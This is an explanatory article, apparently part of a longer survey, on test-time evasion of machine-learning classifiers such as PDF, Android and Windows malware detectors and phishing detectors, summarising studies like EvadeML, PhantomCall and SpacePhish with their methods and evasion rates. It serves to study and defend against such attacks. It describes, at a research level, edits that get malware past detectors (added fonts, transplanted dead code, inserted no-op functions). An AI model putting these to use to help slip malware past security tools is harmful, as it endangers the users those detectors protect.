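# What an attacker can change at test time: inputs, feature vectors and individual features

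## Test-time evasion and the path from object to decision

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort things into categories. Spam filters are classifiers, as are many malware detectors, network intrusion detectors and systems that recognise objects in photographs. Their designers normally assume that future data will resemble the training data. Spammers and malware writers have a strong incentive to break that assumption, and they can do so by studying a filter and changing what they send. Test-time evasion means changing what a trained classifier is given to classify, so that it decides wrongly, without altering its training or parameters.

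In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the research back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words could get an email past a simple spam filter and leave the message readable. Ten years later, Szegedy and colleagues found that changes almost too small to see could make a deep network misclassify an image, and they called such inputs adversarial examples.

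A spammer edits an email, but a researcher simulating a spammer often edits the list of numbers that the filter computes from the email. This is quicker, but it may allow changes that no real email could produce. Whether a filter that withstands edited numbers also withstands edited emails depends on how the filter converts emails into numbers.

### From file to decision

PDF malware is a good example because researchers have studied attacks on its detectors more than attacks on detectors for any other document type. A PDF is a graph of objects that do things like display text, draw images or run scripts, and keywords inside each object specify its function. Most malicious PDFs contain a script that exploits a flaw in the program that opens them. The keyword for a script is therefore some evidence that a PDF is malicious, but many harmless PDFs contain it too.

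*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2018) describes the same chain of components in every learning-based PDF detector. A parser opens the file, z, and extracts the parts that matter for detection, either statically, without running anything, or dynamically, by executing the script in a controlled environment. The detector then converts those parts into a fixed-length list of numbers, the feature vector x. In the detector Slayer, for instance, each number is the count of one keyword. The function from file to vector is the feature extractor, φ, so x = φ(z). The trained model, f, turns the vector into a single score, and the detector flags the file as malicious if f(x) ≥ 0 and lets it through otherwise. The set of all possible PDF files is the problem space, and the set of all possible vectors is the feature space.

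A toy detector with invented weights shows the arithmetic. Let it count three keywords: one for scripts (x₁), one for actions that run when the file opens (x₂), and one for fonts (x₃). Its learned score is

f(x) = 1.5x₁ + 1.0x₂ − 0.5x₃ − 1.0.

A malicious file with one of each has the vector (1, 1, 1) and a score of 1.0, so the detector flags it. Adding three fonts would change the vector to (1, 1, 4) and lower the score to −0.5, so the file would pass. Removing the script instead would change the vector to (0, 1, 1) and also lower the score to −0.5. But if the script was the attack, the file would then be harmless, and the detector would be right to let it through.

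An attacker most naturally starts with the file. She wrote it and can change any byte of it, and her changes then go through the parser and the extractor. Some edits never reach the feature vector. Biggio and Roli give the example of inserting code that never runs, which leaves the features unchanged if the detector computes them from the program's behaviour. The attacker can also change the file to exploit the parser, which may extract something different from what the victim's PDF reader opens. Maiorca and colleagues warn that parsers written specially for one detector are especially prone to bugs, and report that researchers easily evaded the one in a detector called PDFRate.

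The feature vector x exists only briefly in the defender's memory, and an outsider who could overwrite it there could presumably overwrite the verdict too. Researchers still often change the vector directly, because f is a mathematical function of x and they can compute which change to x lowers the score fastest. To turn the result into an attack, someone still has to find a working file with that vector, and there may not be one.

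The defender can change the threshold at the end of the chain. A file that scores just below it is detected as soon as the defender makes the detector slightly stricter. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) therefore models an attacker who lowers the score as far as she can.

### Evasion and poisoning

An attacker can also intervene before this chain begins by tampering with the model's training data, which is called poisoning. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes the difference between evasion and poisoning geometrically. A classifier divides the feature space with a decision boundary. Evasion moves a sample across that boundary, whereas poisoning moves the boundary itself and leaves the sample unchanged.

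Evasion suits an attacker who can change the object being classified, such as someone who redesigns her own malicious PDF so that it passes. An attacker who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app cannot edit that app, so she has to influence the training data instead.

Evasion and poisoning can overlap in systems that keep learning after deployment. If an intrusion detector accepts malicious traffic and then learns from it as normal traffic, the evasion also poisons the model. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, classify such cases as evasion because the poisoning is usually a by-product and works only if the evasion does. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and then, at test time, gives the model an input containing it. Backdoor attacks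 fall outside test-time evasion as defined here because they tamper with training.

The literature uses several names for the same division. Older papers call attacks on training "causative" and attacks on a finished model "exploratory". Exploratory attacks include both evasion and attempts to extract private information.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model is a written set of assumptions about the attacker. Biggio and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Security researchers call the goal in evasion an integrity violation, which means that a malicious file gets past the classifier while the system otherwise runs normally. The goal can range from getting one particular file through to getting any malicious file through. If the classifier has more than two classes, the attacker may also want a specific wrong class or accept any wrong class.

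An attacker may know the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. A white-box attacker knows all of these. A black-box attacker can do little more than submit inputs and observe the answers, and gray-box attackers fall in the wide range in between.

An attacker's capability is what she can change, and knowing more about the detector doesn't expand it. In the toy detector, a white-box attacker can see that the script keyword has the largest of the three weights, but she can't remove the keyword if her attack needs the script.

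Biggio and colleagues built this limit into an experiment on real data. They trained support vector machines (SVMs), a standard type of classifier, on keyword counts from malicious and harmless PDFs, using about 100 keywords in each run. Removing an embedded object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, while adding one is easy, so they let the simulated attacker raise counts but never lower them, even with perfect knowledge of the model. With the detector set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, that attacker could still evade the linear SVM almost every time by adding 5 to 10 keywords. An attacker who did not know the learned parameters, and who trained a substitute model on just 100 samples labelled by the target, did only slightly worse. Hiding the parameters therefore gave the defender little protection in this setting.

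Suciu and colleagues explicitly separate the features each attacker can read from those she can write. For example, an attacker may know the features used by a program that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit, but be unable to alter them because they come from several vulnerability databases she does not control. The features she cannot write may cancel the effect of those she can. An attacker may also alter a secret feature indirectly, without learning its value.

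### How threat models describe capability

Biggio and colleagues require an analyst to state which features of each attack sample the attacker can modify, and how. They note that "correlated feature values can not be modified independently." In a PDF, for example, an object that holds an embedded file typically contains separate keywords for its type, the length of its data and its compression method, so inserting the object raises several keyword counts together. Suciu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an attacker who posts tweets to shift word frequencies also shifts every feature based on the number of tweets.

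The PDF experiment does not fully reflect the remark. It prevents keyword counts from falling, caps each count at 100, and limits the total number of additions. These constraints account for the direction of change that the file format allows but not for dependencies between keywords, so any count could rise alone within the limits.

Biggio and Roli generalise the requirement. They collect everything the attacker may do to her samples in a set of allowed modifications, written Φ (a capital letter, and unrelated to the feature extractor φ). The best attack is then whichever member of Φ serves her goal best, given what she knows. The set can contain anything, including the condition that malicious code must still work after the change. They are careful to add that only in some cases can one translate it into limits on feature values. When they write out the optimisation problem for evasion,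 though, Φ shrinks to two conditions on the vector:

d(x, x′) ≤ d_max and x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub.

A distance constraint limits how far the altered vector x′ may lie from the original x. A box constraint gives every feature its own lower and upper bound. Neither can express a rule such as "if this count rises, that one must rise too".

Rosenberg and colleagues classify an attacker's capability by what the attack produces. A feature-vector attack turns one feature vector into another, while an end-to-end attack produces a working object, such as a program that runs, a phishing address or a spam email. They regard feature-vector attacks as usually hypothetical, and they note that most of the attacks on traffic anomaly detectors in their survey are of this kind, because the papers alter statistics about packets without showing how to generate the packets. Their taxonomy also records which features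 an attack changes and in what file format, since the same feature can be easy to alter in one format and hard in another. For example, changing a word in an email is simple, but changing a piece of text inside a Windows program may break the program.

Calling an attack "hypothetical" because it produces a feature vector without a file is probably too harsh as a general rule. A file that matches the vector may still exist, in which case the attack was only unfinished. But a paper that produces only the vector has not shown that the attack is possible.

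The most official of these taxonomies comes from NIST, the US standards institute, which published a new edition of its report AI 100-2 in March 2025. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) lists six attacker capabilities, including control of training data, control of the model and the ability to query it. The capability that defines evasion is "testing data control", the ability to "add perturbations to testing samples at model deployment time". This entry is coarser than the 2014 requirement because it does not specify whether the attacker perturbs the object or the vector, or which features she can change. Two papers can therefore both claim "testing data control" and give their attackers very different powers. A later passage on cybersecurity data does state that adversarial examples must respect the semantics of the application and the way features represent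 it, and that methods designed for continuous data such as images produce infeasible examples there. The report also cites Suciu and colleagues on degrees of knowledge, but its list of capabilities does not include the set of features an attacker can modify.

### Norms and budgets

Most evasion experiments limit the size of the attacker's change. Subtracting the original vector from the altered one gives the perturbation, δ = x′ − x, which lists the change to each feature. A norm reduces that list to a single number, and a perturbation budget caps that number. Four norms are common, and they can rank the same perturbations differently.

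| Norm | What it measures | Value for δ = (3, 0, −4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many features changed | 2 |
| ℓ1 | the sizes of all the changes, added up | 7 |
| ℓ2 | the straight-line distance between the two vectors | 5 |
| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | 4 |

The choice of norm affects how an attacked image looks. According to Biggio and Roli, attacks under an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget usually alter all the pixels slightly, which looks like a faint blur, while an ℓ1 budget leads to large changes in a few pixels, which look like salt-and-pepper noise. Biggio and colleagues used ℓ1 for both of their experiments. On handwritten digits of 784 pixels, each with a grey level from 0 to 255, the attacker could change the pixels by at most 5,000 grey levels in total. On PDFs, the ℓ1 norm is the number of added keywords. Raising the budget in steps and recording the error rate at each one gives what they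 call a security evaluation curve, which is more informative than a result at one arbitrary budget.

Biggio and colleagues want the distance to reflect how much a change hinders the attack; a PDF with many added objects, for example, takes longer to transmit and infects fewer machines. A norm on its own does not guarantee this. In the toy detector, deleting the script is a change of size 1 under ℓ1, and adding three fonts is a change of size 3, so a budget of 1 would allow the deletion, which destroys the attack, and rule out the added fonts, which work. For some features, size hardly means anything. Rosenberg and colleagues consider a detector that records a program's calls to the operating system, and ask whether replacing a call that writes a file with one that reads a file is a smaller change than replacing it with one that writes to the system registry, a question with no sensible answer.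 Small budgets suit images better than programs because an image with a slightly different pixel is still an image.

### Three levels of manipulation

A budget therefore limits how much an attacker may change, but what she changes has to be specified separately. She may change inputs, feature vectors or individual features, though these names for the three levels are not standard. Rosenberg and colleagues' end-to-end attacks belong to the first level, and their feature-vector attacks belong to the second or third. A box constraint alone describes the third.

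Input-level manipulation changes the object, from z to z′, and lets the feature extractor compute the new vector, x′ = φ(z′).

Feature-level manipulation changes the feature vector directly, from x to x′, possibly under constraints that tie features together.

Independent-feature manipulation changes each feature within its own range, whatever values the other features take.

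## Changing the object itself

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give a formal definition of attacks that use input-level manipulation, which they call problem-space attacks. Their starting point is the transformation, a function that takes one object and returns another, for example by inserting a page into a PDF. Attackers usually need several transformations in a row, so the definition uses a sequence:

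T = Tₙ ∘ … ∘ T₂ ∘ T₁.

T₁ acts on the original object z, T₂ acts on the result, and so on. The changed object is z′ = T(z), and the model receives φ(T(z)). The attacker's problem is then to

choose T to minimise f(φ(T(z))), subject to T(z) ⊨ Γ.

Γ stands for the problem-space constraints, which are the requirements on the changed object, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The attack succeeds if the score falls below zero. If there are more than two classes, Pierazzi and colleagues subtract the score of the class the attacker wants from the highest score of any other class, so the result is also negative when the attack succeeds.

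In the toy PDF detector example, suppose each transformation inserts a page that uses one font. The first page lowers the malicious file's score from 1.0 to 0.5, and the second lowers it to exactly 0. The detector still flags a score of 0, so the attacker needs a sequence of three transformations.

### Four constraints on the changed object

Pierazzi and colleagues divide Γ into four constraints. Earlier papers had mentioned these constraints, but none had combined them into a set that every attack should specify.

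*Available transformations* are the edits that the attacker can make automatically. In software, she may be able to add operating system calls that have no effect, but not to delete existing calls. In an image, she may change any pixel as long as its value stays a whole number from 0 to 255. She has fewer options if the image has to exist physically. Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames, so they could use only colours that a printer can produce.

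The changed object must also keep the behaviour or meaning the attacker cares about (*preserved semantics*). Malware that downloads further malware still has to download it, and a picture of a dog should still show a dog. For images, researchers usually try to ensure this with a norm budget, which limits how much the pixel values can change. The budget is only a proxy, because it assumes that an image with pixel values close to the original still shows the same thing.

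*Plausibility* is whether the altered object looks normal to a person who inspects it. Quiring and colleagues, who altered source code to disguise who had written it, surveyed developers on whether the result looked like code a human would write. The spectacle frames had smooth transitions between colours so that they could pass for an ordinary pair. Computers can rarely check this constraint, and many researchers don't check it at all.

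Many systems process an object before the classifier receives it, and *robustness to preprocessing* requires the attack to still work afterwards. An analysis tool may strip code that can never run, and an image service may compress a picture, erasing faint changes to its pixels. Formally, A(T(z)) = T(z) for every preprocessing step A that the attacker expects. This condition is stricter than necessary. Compression alters nearly every photograph, so hardly any image would satisfy the equation, but the attacker only needs the compressed picture to be misclassified as well.

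The journal version, by Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, lists "absent artifacts" in place of robustness to preprocessing. The new name seems to cover a wider concern, since an edit can leave traces that a defender could find with a simple rule even if no preprocessing step would remove them.

The constraints make it easier to see what is wrong with an attack. For example, Grosse and colleagues evaded an Android malware detector by adding lines to the manifest, the file that lists an app's components and the permissions it requests. The app works as before, so the attack preserves semantics. But a defender can remove the attack by discarding permissions that the code never uses. Yang and colleagues moved code around within malicious apps, which looks more natural, but according to Pierazzi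 and colleagues, this broke most of the modified apps.

### Checking that a program still does the same thing

Two programs are semantically equivalent if they behave the same way on every input. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs. Suppose one program prints "done", and another runs an arbitrary program P, discards its output, and then prints "done". The two are equivalent only if P eventually stops. An algorithm that decided equivalence would therefore also decide whether P stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 no algorithm can do for every P.

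Some individual changes are still provably safe. If an attacker appends bytes to the end of a program and nothing reads them, the program runs as it did before. Pierazzi and colleagues call this preserving semantics by construction. When researchers can't prove that a change is safe, they have to run the original and changed versions and compare them. The formal definition reflects this practice by counting z and z′ as equivalent relative to a set of tests, Υ, if every test in the set gives the same result for both.

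Equivalence relative to a set of tests is only as convincing as the tests. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) reviews how earlier studies of Android malware tested their modified apps. Most relied on smoke tests, which check that an app installs and perhaps that it opens. Malicious code often runs as a background service, so an app can open normally after losing the function that made it malware. Some studies also ran the apps for longer and looked for crashes or particular messages in the system log, often by hand and on few apps. Scano and colleagues argue that such limited testing has led studies to greatly overestimate their success rates. Their own test compares the logs and system call sequences of the original and modified apps.

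### Searching with and without a gradient

Even a short list of transformations allows an enormous number of sequences. If φ is differentiable, as it is when a neural network computes its own features from pixels, the attacker can compute the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the score. She can then use it to choose changes that lower the score. Feature extractors for software are typically neither differentiable nor invertible. For example, a keyword count has no gradient with respect to the bytes of a file, and no formula turns a list of counts back into a working file.

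One way around this is what Pierazzi and colleagues call problem-driven search. The attacker makes random edits to the object, keeps the variants that the model scores lower, and edits those again. She doesn't need to know how the model works, but she needs many queries and a way to discard the variants she has broken.

Gradient-driven search starts in the feature space instead. The attacker works out which feature changes would lower the score fastest, then looks for a transformation of the object that produces roughly those changes. The toy detector's gradient is its list of weights, (1.5, 1.0, −0.5), so an attacker who knows the weights knows that each extra font lowers the score by 0.5. Without the weights, she would have to make random insertions and notice which ones lowered the score. Using the gradient takes fewer queries, but the attacker must know the model or a good substitute,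 and needs an approximate way to turn feature changes into changes to the object.

The two can also be combined. Li and colleagues attacked text classifiers by using gradients to find the most influential words when they had access to the model. Without that access, they left out each word in turn and recorded how the score changed.

### EvadeML and 500 malicious PDFs

*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) introduces a mutation search called EvadeML and tests it on two PDF malware detectors. The attacker can submit any number of files and sees the exact score of each. She knows roughly what kind of features the detectors use (the structure of the PDF), but nothing about the algorithm or its parameters. She can delete an object from the file, replace it, or insert another object after it, taking the new objects from three harmless PDFs.

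Both detectors had done extremely well on ordinary test data. PDFrate combines 1,000 decision trees, and its score is the fraction that vote "malicious", with a threshold of 0.5. Xu and colleagues used an open-source re-implementation with 135 features, such as the number of fonts and the positions of objects in the file. Hidost is an SVM with 6,087 features, each indicating whether a particular path through a PDF's tree of objects is present. Its designers built it to resist evasion.

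To check that a variant still worked as malware, EvadeML opened it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with a vulnerable version of Adobe's PDF reader and a simulated internet. A variant passed if it tried to contact the same hosts and web addresses as the original. The search against PDFrate then ranked variants by a fitness function:

fitness(z′) = 0.5 − score(z′) if the malicious behaviour survived, and the lowest possible value if it did not.

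Any variant with positive fitness both worked and evaded detection. The search kept 48 variants at a time, ran for up to 20 generations, and replaced broken variants with the original file or the best variants found so far. It also reused sequences of edits that had succeeded on earlier files.

Xu and colleagues started from an archive of 10,980 malicious PDFs, of which only 1,414 showed network activity in the sandbox. Unpacking and rebuilding these files and removing duplicates left 1,384. PDFrate detected 1,378 of them, but Hidost detected only 502, missing almost two thirds before any attack began. The experiment used the 500 files that both detectors caught.

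| | PDFrate | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Original files with an evasive variant | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Evasive variants found | 16,985 | 2,859 |
| Average time per original file | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Original files whose variants also evaded the other detector | 2 | 388 |

All of this ran on one desktop computer, and the sandbox took up most of the time. The attack evaded the detector designed to resist evasion three times faster than it evaded the other. Variants made to evade Hidost often evaded PDFrate as well, so for 388 of the files an attacker would not have needed to query PDFrate.

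The successful variants also show what the detectors had learned. One file's PDFrate score fell from 0.998 to 0.43 after the search inserted some harmless pages. The most influential change was the increase in the number of fonts from 0 to 70. Malware authors rarely bother to include text, so PDFrate had learned to associate a lack of fonts with malware. However, an attacker can add fonts without affecting the exploit.

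More surprisingly, PDFrate's count of script keywords fell in 10,728 of the 16,985 variants. In the toy detector, the script keyword disappears only if the script does, but the PDF reader in the experiment ran scripts even where the keyword was missing. An analyst would have been wrong to rule out this change on the grounds that the attack needs its script. Xu and colleagues found it only because they edited real files and ran them.

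The attack depends on exact scores, and Xu and colleagues concede that a detector that hid its scores or added noise to them might make the search infeasible. The sandbox test covers only network behaviour. Pierazzi and colleagues add that EvadeML is vulnerable to preprocessing, since a defender could stop using features such as the presence of fonts. Xu and colleagues doubt that this would help for long, because they suspect that nearly all the features in both detectors are just as superficial.

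### Moving harmless code into Android malware

Pierazzi and colleagues designed their own attack to satisfy all four constraints. They assumed a white-box attacker and used a gradient-driven search. They attacked DREBIN, a linear SVM whose features indicate whether an app contains each of many components, such as permissions, web addresses and screens. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a variant that limits the weight of any single feature, so an attacker has to change more features to alter the decision.

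The attacker may only add code, and the code comes from real harmless apps. She looks up the features that DREBIN most strongly associates with harmless apps, finds apps that contain them, and copies the relevant pieces of code along with their dependencies. The dependencies bring side-effect features, which are features that change only because the altered app has to satisfy the constraints. A greedy algorithm then picks the pieces that lower the score most. The added code sits behind conditions that are always false but hard for an analysis tool to resolve, so it never runs and the tool has trouble recognising it as dead. Each piece may add at most one permission, which can't be one that Android's documentation lists as dangerous.

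The dataset held about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malware. Pierazzi and colleagues trained on a random 66% and tested on the rest, which included 5,952 malicious apps. The plain SVM detected 5,330 of these. Sec-SVM, which is more resistant to attack, detected considerably fewer, at 4,108. They attacked only the detected apps. In a low-confidence version, the attacker stopped as soon as the app was classified as harmless, while in a high-confidence version, she continued until the app's score was well inside the range of real harmless apps.

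Every app that the software managed to build evaded its detector, in both versions of the attack and against both detectors. But the code-analysis tool often crashed. It finished without errors for 89.5% of apps in the low-confidence attack on the plain SVM, and for only 73.3% in the high-confidence attack on Sec-SVM. Pierazzi and colleagues left the crashes out of the success rate because bugs in a research prototype caused them. That is reasonable for judging whether the detector can resist the attack, but the lower figures are the right ones for estimating how often this particular program would produce an evasive app.

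To evade Sec-SVM, the attacker had to change more than 50 of 10,000 features on average. Modifying an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. Sec-SVM was more robust than the plain SVM by the usual measure of distance in the feature space, since it forced the attacker to change more features. But this took the attacker little extra effort, because one piece of transplanted code can add many features at once. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM were also similar in their overall statistics to those that evaded the plain SVM. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features had overestimated how robust Sec-SVM was. Cortellazzi and colleagues tested the approach on a dataset of 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018 and again evaded both detectors.

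The evidence is weakest on whether the apps still worked. Pierazzi and colleagues argued that they did by construction, since the new code never runs, and confirmed that the apps installed and started on an emulator. Scano and colleagues object that transplanting code often causes the build to fail or produces a malformed app. In one of their examples, adding a single web address brings in the entire class that contained it and several placeholder classes. They rate the share of working apps from this method as low. They are promoting a rival attack, but their objection is sound, because the argument assumes that the tool builds the app correctly, and checking only that the app installs and starts would miss many of the cases in which it does not.

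Android detectors are still vulnerable even if the objection is right. Scano and colleagues' own attack makes smaller edits, including additions and changes to existing code, and they check its output with their stricter test. The attack had high evasion rates against four detectors that use different features. It also roughly halved the number of detections by commercial scanners on VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus products on the same file.

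### PhantomCall and Windows malware

*PhantomCall* (2026) applies a mutation search to Windows programs. Some recent detectors examine a program's function call graph, a map of which functions call which others. The attacker can add new functions to a program and make existing code call them. Unlike the transplanted code in the Android study, these functions run, but they don't change the program's state. The attacker learns only the probability of malware that the detector assigns to each file she submits.

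Of the three detectors, MalConv reads raw bytes, MalGraph combines the call graph with the control flow inside each function, and SAFE+GNN uses the call graph and the content of its functions. The malware dates from 2025, and the experiment includes only files that the detector caught before the attack. Each detector ran at two thresholds, set to wrongly flag 0.1% and 1% of harmless programs. For comparison, the study ran MalGuise, an earlier attack that rearranges control flow but adds no functions.

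| Detector and false alarm rate | Evasion by MalGuise | Evasion by PhantomCall (greedy search) | Tested PhantomCall variants that kept their behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, 0.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 86.3% |
| MalConv, 1% | 97.1% | 98.3% | 87.0% |
| MalGraph, 0.1% | 91.1% | 96.8% | 90.0% |
| MalGraph, 1% | 82.2% | 96.9% | 93.0% |
| SAFE+GNN, 0.1% | 1.9% | 97.4% | 93.7% |
| SAFE+GNN, 1% | 0.9% | 85.0% | 97.0% |

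The last column comes from a more demanding test than the one in the Android study of 2019. Malware can behave differently from one run to the next, so the study ran each original program twice in a sandbox and measured how much its sequence of system calls varied. It then ran the modified version once. That version passed if its sequence differed from the original's by less than a threshold set near the top of the range of natural variation. Of the 1,706 variants tested, 147 failed. Many of the failures in the attacks on MalConv and MalGraph were programs that look for data at a fixed position in their own file, and the attack had moved that data.

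The evasion rates count every file that passed the detector, including those that would have failed this test. If the tested files are typical, a rate of 100% against MalConv at the 0.1% threshold is therefore closer to 86%. The correction is modest, but readers of most earlier studies cannot make it.

The effort varied greatly with the detector. For most files, changing one call was enough to evade MalConv and MalGraph, and the added code typically made up less than half a percent of the file. SAFE+GNN averages over all the functions in a program, so the attacker had to add thousands of functions to shift the average. At the 1% threshold, this enlarged a typical file by 16.5%, and the attack produced nine evasive files an hour, compared with 245 for MalConv.

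*PhantomCall* also reports what a defender could do about the artifacts. Every modified file contained executable code in an unusual section, but so did 9.5% of harmless programs. A narrower rule, which flagged files in which none of the functions in that section call any others, caught 99.9% of the modified files and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless ones. When the attacker linked the added functions to one another, the rule's detection rate fell to 10.5%, but the links also reduced evasion of SAFE+GNN from 85.0% to 50.7% at the 1% threshold. The rule was therefore of some use even against an attacker who adapted to it. Hardening the detectors with a few hundred attack examples reduced evasion at the same threshold to 26% for SAFE+GNN but only to about 80% for the other two.

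### What success and failure establish

A successful attack at the input level proves that the detector misclassifies at least one working object, whether the attacker found it by luck or by calculation. The proof is only as strong as the test used to check that the object still works, so the quality of the sandbox matters as much as the evasion rate.

A failed search for an evasive object proves much less than a successful one. Showing that a detector is robust would require ruling out every sequence of transformations, including those nobody has thought of. A search may fail because no evasive object exists, but it may also have stopped too early or lacked the right kind of edit. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that if their method, EvadeML, found nothing against some detector, another technique or a patient human might still succeed.

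Hidost's designers tested it against what they called the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack", in which malicious files imitate harmless ones, and the number of missed files rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. EvadeML later evaded Hidost with all 500 files it tried. The designers had assumed that attackers could only add features, but this does not fully explain the difference, because 761 of EvadeML's 2,859 evasive variants only added features.

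SAFE+GNN is an even clearer example. In addition to MalGuise, *PhantomCall* tested a version of its own attack that redirected calls in the same way but added no functions. That version evaded SAFE+GNN for 0.9% of files at the 0.1% threshold and 0.1% of files at the 1% threshold. With the added functions, the rates were 97.4% and 85.0%. A researcher who had tried only MalGuise and the version without added functions would have had good reason to call the detector robust.

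## Changing the feature vector directly

If the attacker changes the vector instead of the object, evasion becomes an ordinary optimisation problem. Pierazzi and colleagues call this a feature-space attack. Given x = φ(z), the attacker's task is to

choose δ to minimise f(x + δ), subject to δ ⊨ Ω.

The attacker now changes the numbers in the feature vector directly instead of editing the input, so the problem doesn't involve a file, a parser or a sandbox. Ω stands for the feature constraints, the written rules for which changes she may make to the vector. The attack succeeds if the best perturbation, δ*, brings the score below zero, or below −κ if she wants a safety margin of κ.

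In the toy PDF detector, the weights are 1.5 for scripts, 1.0 for actions that run on opening, and −0.5 for fonts. Suppose Ω lets the counts rise but never fall, and limits the attacker to five additions. Her best choice is to add five fonts, so δ* = (0, 0, 5). The vector changes from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 6), and the score falls from 1.0 to −1.5. The best δ for a neural network is harder to find, but she can use the gradient with respect to x to choose the direction of each small step.

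Ω can be strict or loose. Pierazzi and colleagues give norm budgets and box constraints as examples, but the definition also allows rules that relate one feature to another. Some attacks also penalise vectors far from the training data. This keeps x′ close to the vectors of real objects, but there may still be no object with exactly that vector.

In some studies of feature-level manipulation, the attacker can overwrite the feature vector inside the detector. In others, the researcher changes the vector because that is easier than changing the object, and hopes the result also holds for attacks that change the object.

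### Attackers with write access

*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) treats write access as a serious possibility. It studies detectors of phishing websites, which imitate legitimate sites to steal passwords and other data. An attacker can change the website itself, interfere with the preprocessing that turns a page into a vector, or change the vector just before the model reads it.

One of their features is the length of the page's address. A phisher whose address has 40 characters can switch to one with 20. An attacker with write access to the preprocessing can keep the address and make the extractor output 20. An attacker with write access to the model's input can set the length to 0, which no real address has. Apruzzese and colleagues assume that the detector checks each vector for impossible values and contradictions between features. Changes during preprocessing have to pass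 this check, while changes at the model's input come after it. The three points of access therefore correspond closely to the three levels of manipulation. Changing the website is input-level manipulation, changing the preprocessing is feature-level manipulation under constraints, and changing the model's input lets an attacker set each feature independently.

Write access to the feature vector is hard to get, but some attackers may have it. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of someone who has taken over a device on which the detector runs. Such an attacker could often overwrite the detector's verdict too, but Apruzzese and colleagues leave that case out because it has nothing to do with machine learning. Write access to features seems most useful to an attacker who can't overwrite the verdict. For instance, their detectors get a site's popularity ranking from an outside service,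 and an attacker who corrupted that service's answers would change only that number in the vector.

They trained 18 detectors, one for each combination of model (logistic regression, a random forest or a convolutional neural network), dataset (two in all) and feature set (features of the page's address, features of its HTML code, or both). For each dataset, they took 100 phishing pages that the best detector had caught and attacked them in 12 ways. None of the attackers could query the detector or see the model's parameters. They repeated the training and testing 50 times with different random splits of the data.

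The exact results are in *Multi-SpacePhish*, the 2024 journal version by Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti. The table below shows the share of phishing pages that the six models using all 57 features detected when the attacker targeted both the address and the HTML. The first website attacker knows roughly which features matter, and the second also knows the extractor's thresholds for them.

| Dataset and model | No attack | Website, rough knowledge | Website, thresholds known | Preprocessing | Model's input |
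|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenodo, neural network | 97% | 94% | 83% | 99% | 15% |
| Zenodo, random forest | 97% | 94% | 94% | 21% | 3% |
| Zenodo, logistic regression | 98% | 32% | 32% | 6% | 0% |
| δPhish, neural network | 95% | 84% | 87% | 82% | 4% |
| δPhish, random forest | 95% | 77% | 92% | 86% | 0% |
| δPhish, logistic regression | 86% | 36% | 63% | 32% | 0% |

An attacker who could change the model's input directly defeated all six models. Changing the website instead seriously harmed only logistic regression, and lowered the other models' detection rates by at most 18 percentage points. Some of these drops were tiny. In the first website attack on Zenodo, the random forest's drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), although the neural network's was (p = 0.002).

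Yuan and colleagues expected the attacks to get stronger from left to right across the table, but the results only loosely matched this. On δPhish, knowing the thresholds made the website attack less effective against all three models. On Zenodo, the preprocessing attack slightly raised the neural network's detection rate. Because the attackers were guessing, they sometimes made a page look more suspicious. Even an attacker who changed the model's input directly had to choose features that mattered to the model. When that attacker changed only the HTML features, the random forest on Zenodo still detected 92% of the pages.

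The table exaggerates how much it matters where the attacker intervenes, because the attacks also differ in size. The attacker at the model's input set 47 of the 57 features to the value the extractor gives to harmless-looking pages. The website attackers aimed at only two features, although their edits affected others. A fairer comparison would have let each attacker search for the best available change.

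Later experiments in the same article support this reading. One change to the page, invisible to visitors, cut the random forest's detection rate on δPhish from 95% to 4% without any write access. On Zenodo, the same change had little effect on models that used all the features. According to the abstract, combining changes at several points can reduce detection from 95% to 0%. But for the HTML-only random forest on δPhish, the invisible change had reduced detection to 0% by itself, so access to the preprocessing added nothing to the combined attack, which included that change.

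### A substitute for changing the object

Researchers more often change the vector as a shortcut. Yuan and colleagues list 14 earlier studies of attacks on phishing detectors, and eight of them changed only vectors. One reason is that many public datasets contain precomputed features without the original pages, so researchers have nothing else to change. Changing a vector is also much faster than running each modified object in a sandbox.

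In this kind of study, a successful δ* is a conjecture that the attacker could build a working object with the vector x + δ*. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that their analysis restores the value of such studies, because an attacker who can write to the feature vector doesn't need a matching object. This is true, but the argument replaces the attacker in the study with a much more powerful one. If a study is about phishers who control only their own websites, its results don't become realistic just because an intruder inside the detector could reproduce them. Apruzzese and colleagues consider such intruders very unlikely in phishing. The journal version is more cautious, and claims only that working with vectors is not *necessarily* a weakness.

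### The inverse mapping problem

Confirming the conjecture requires finding an object z′ such that φ(z′) = x + δ*, which researchers call the inverse mapping problem. The problem would be simple with an inverse of φ, which would turn any vector back into its object. φ usually has no inverse, because a function must be both injective and surjective to have one, and most feature extractors are neither.

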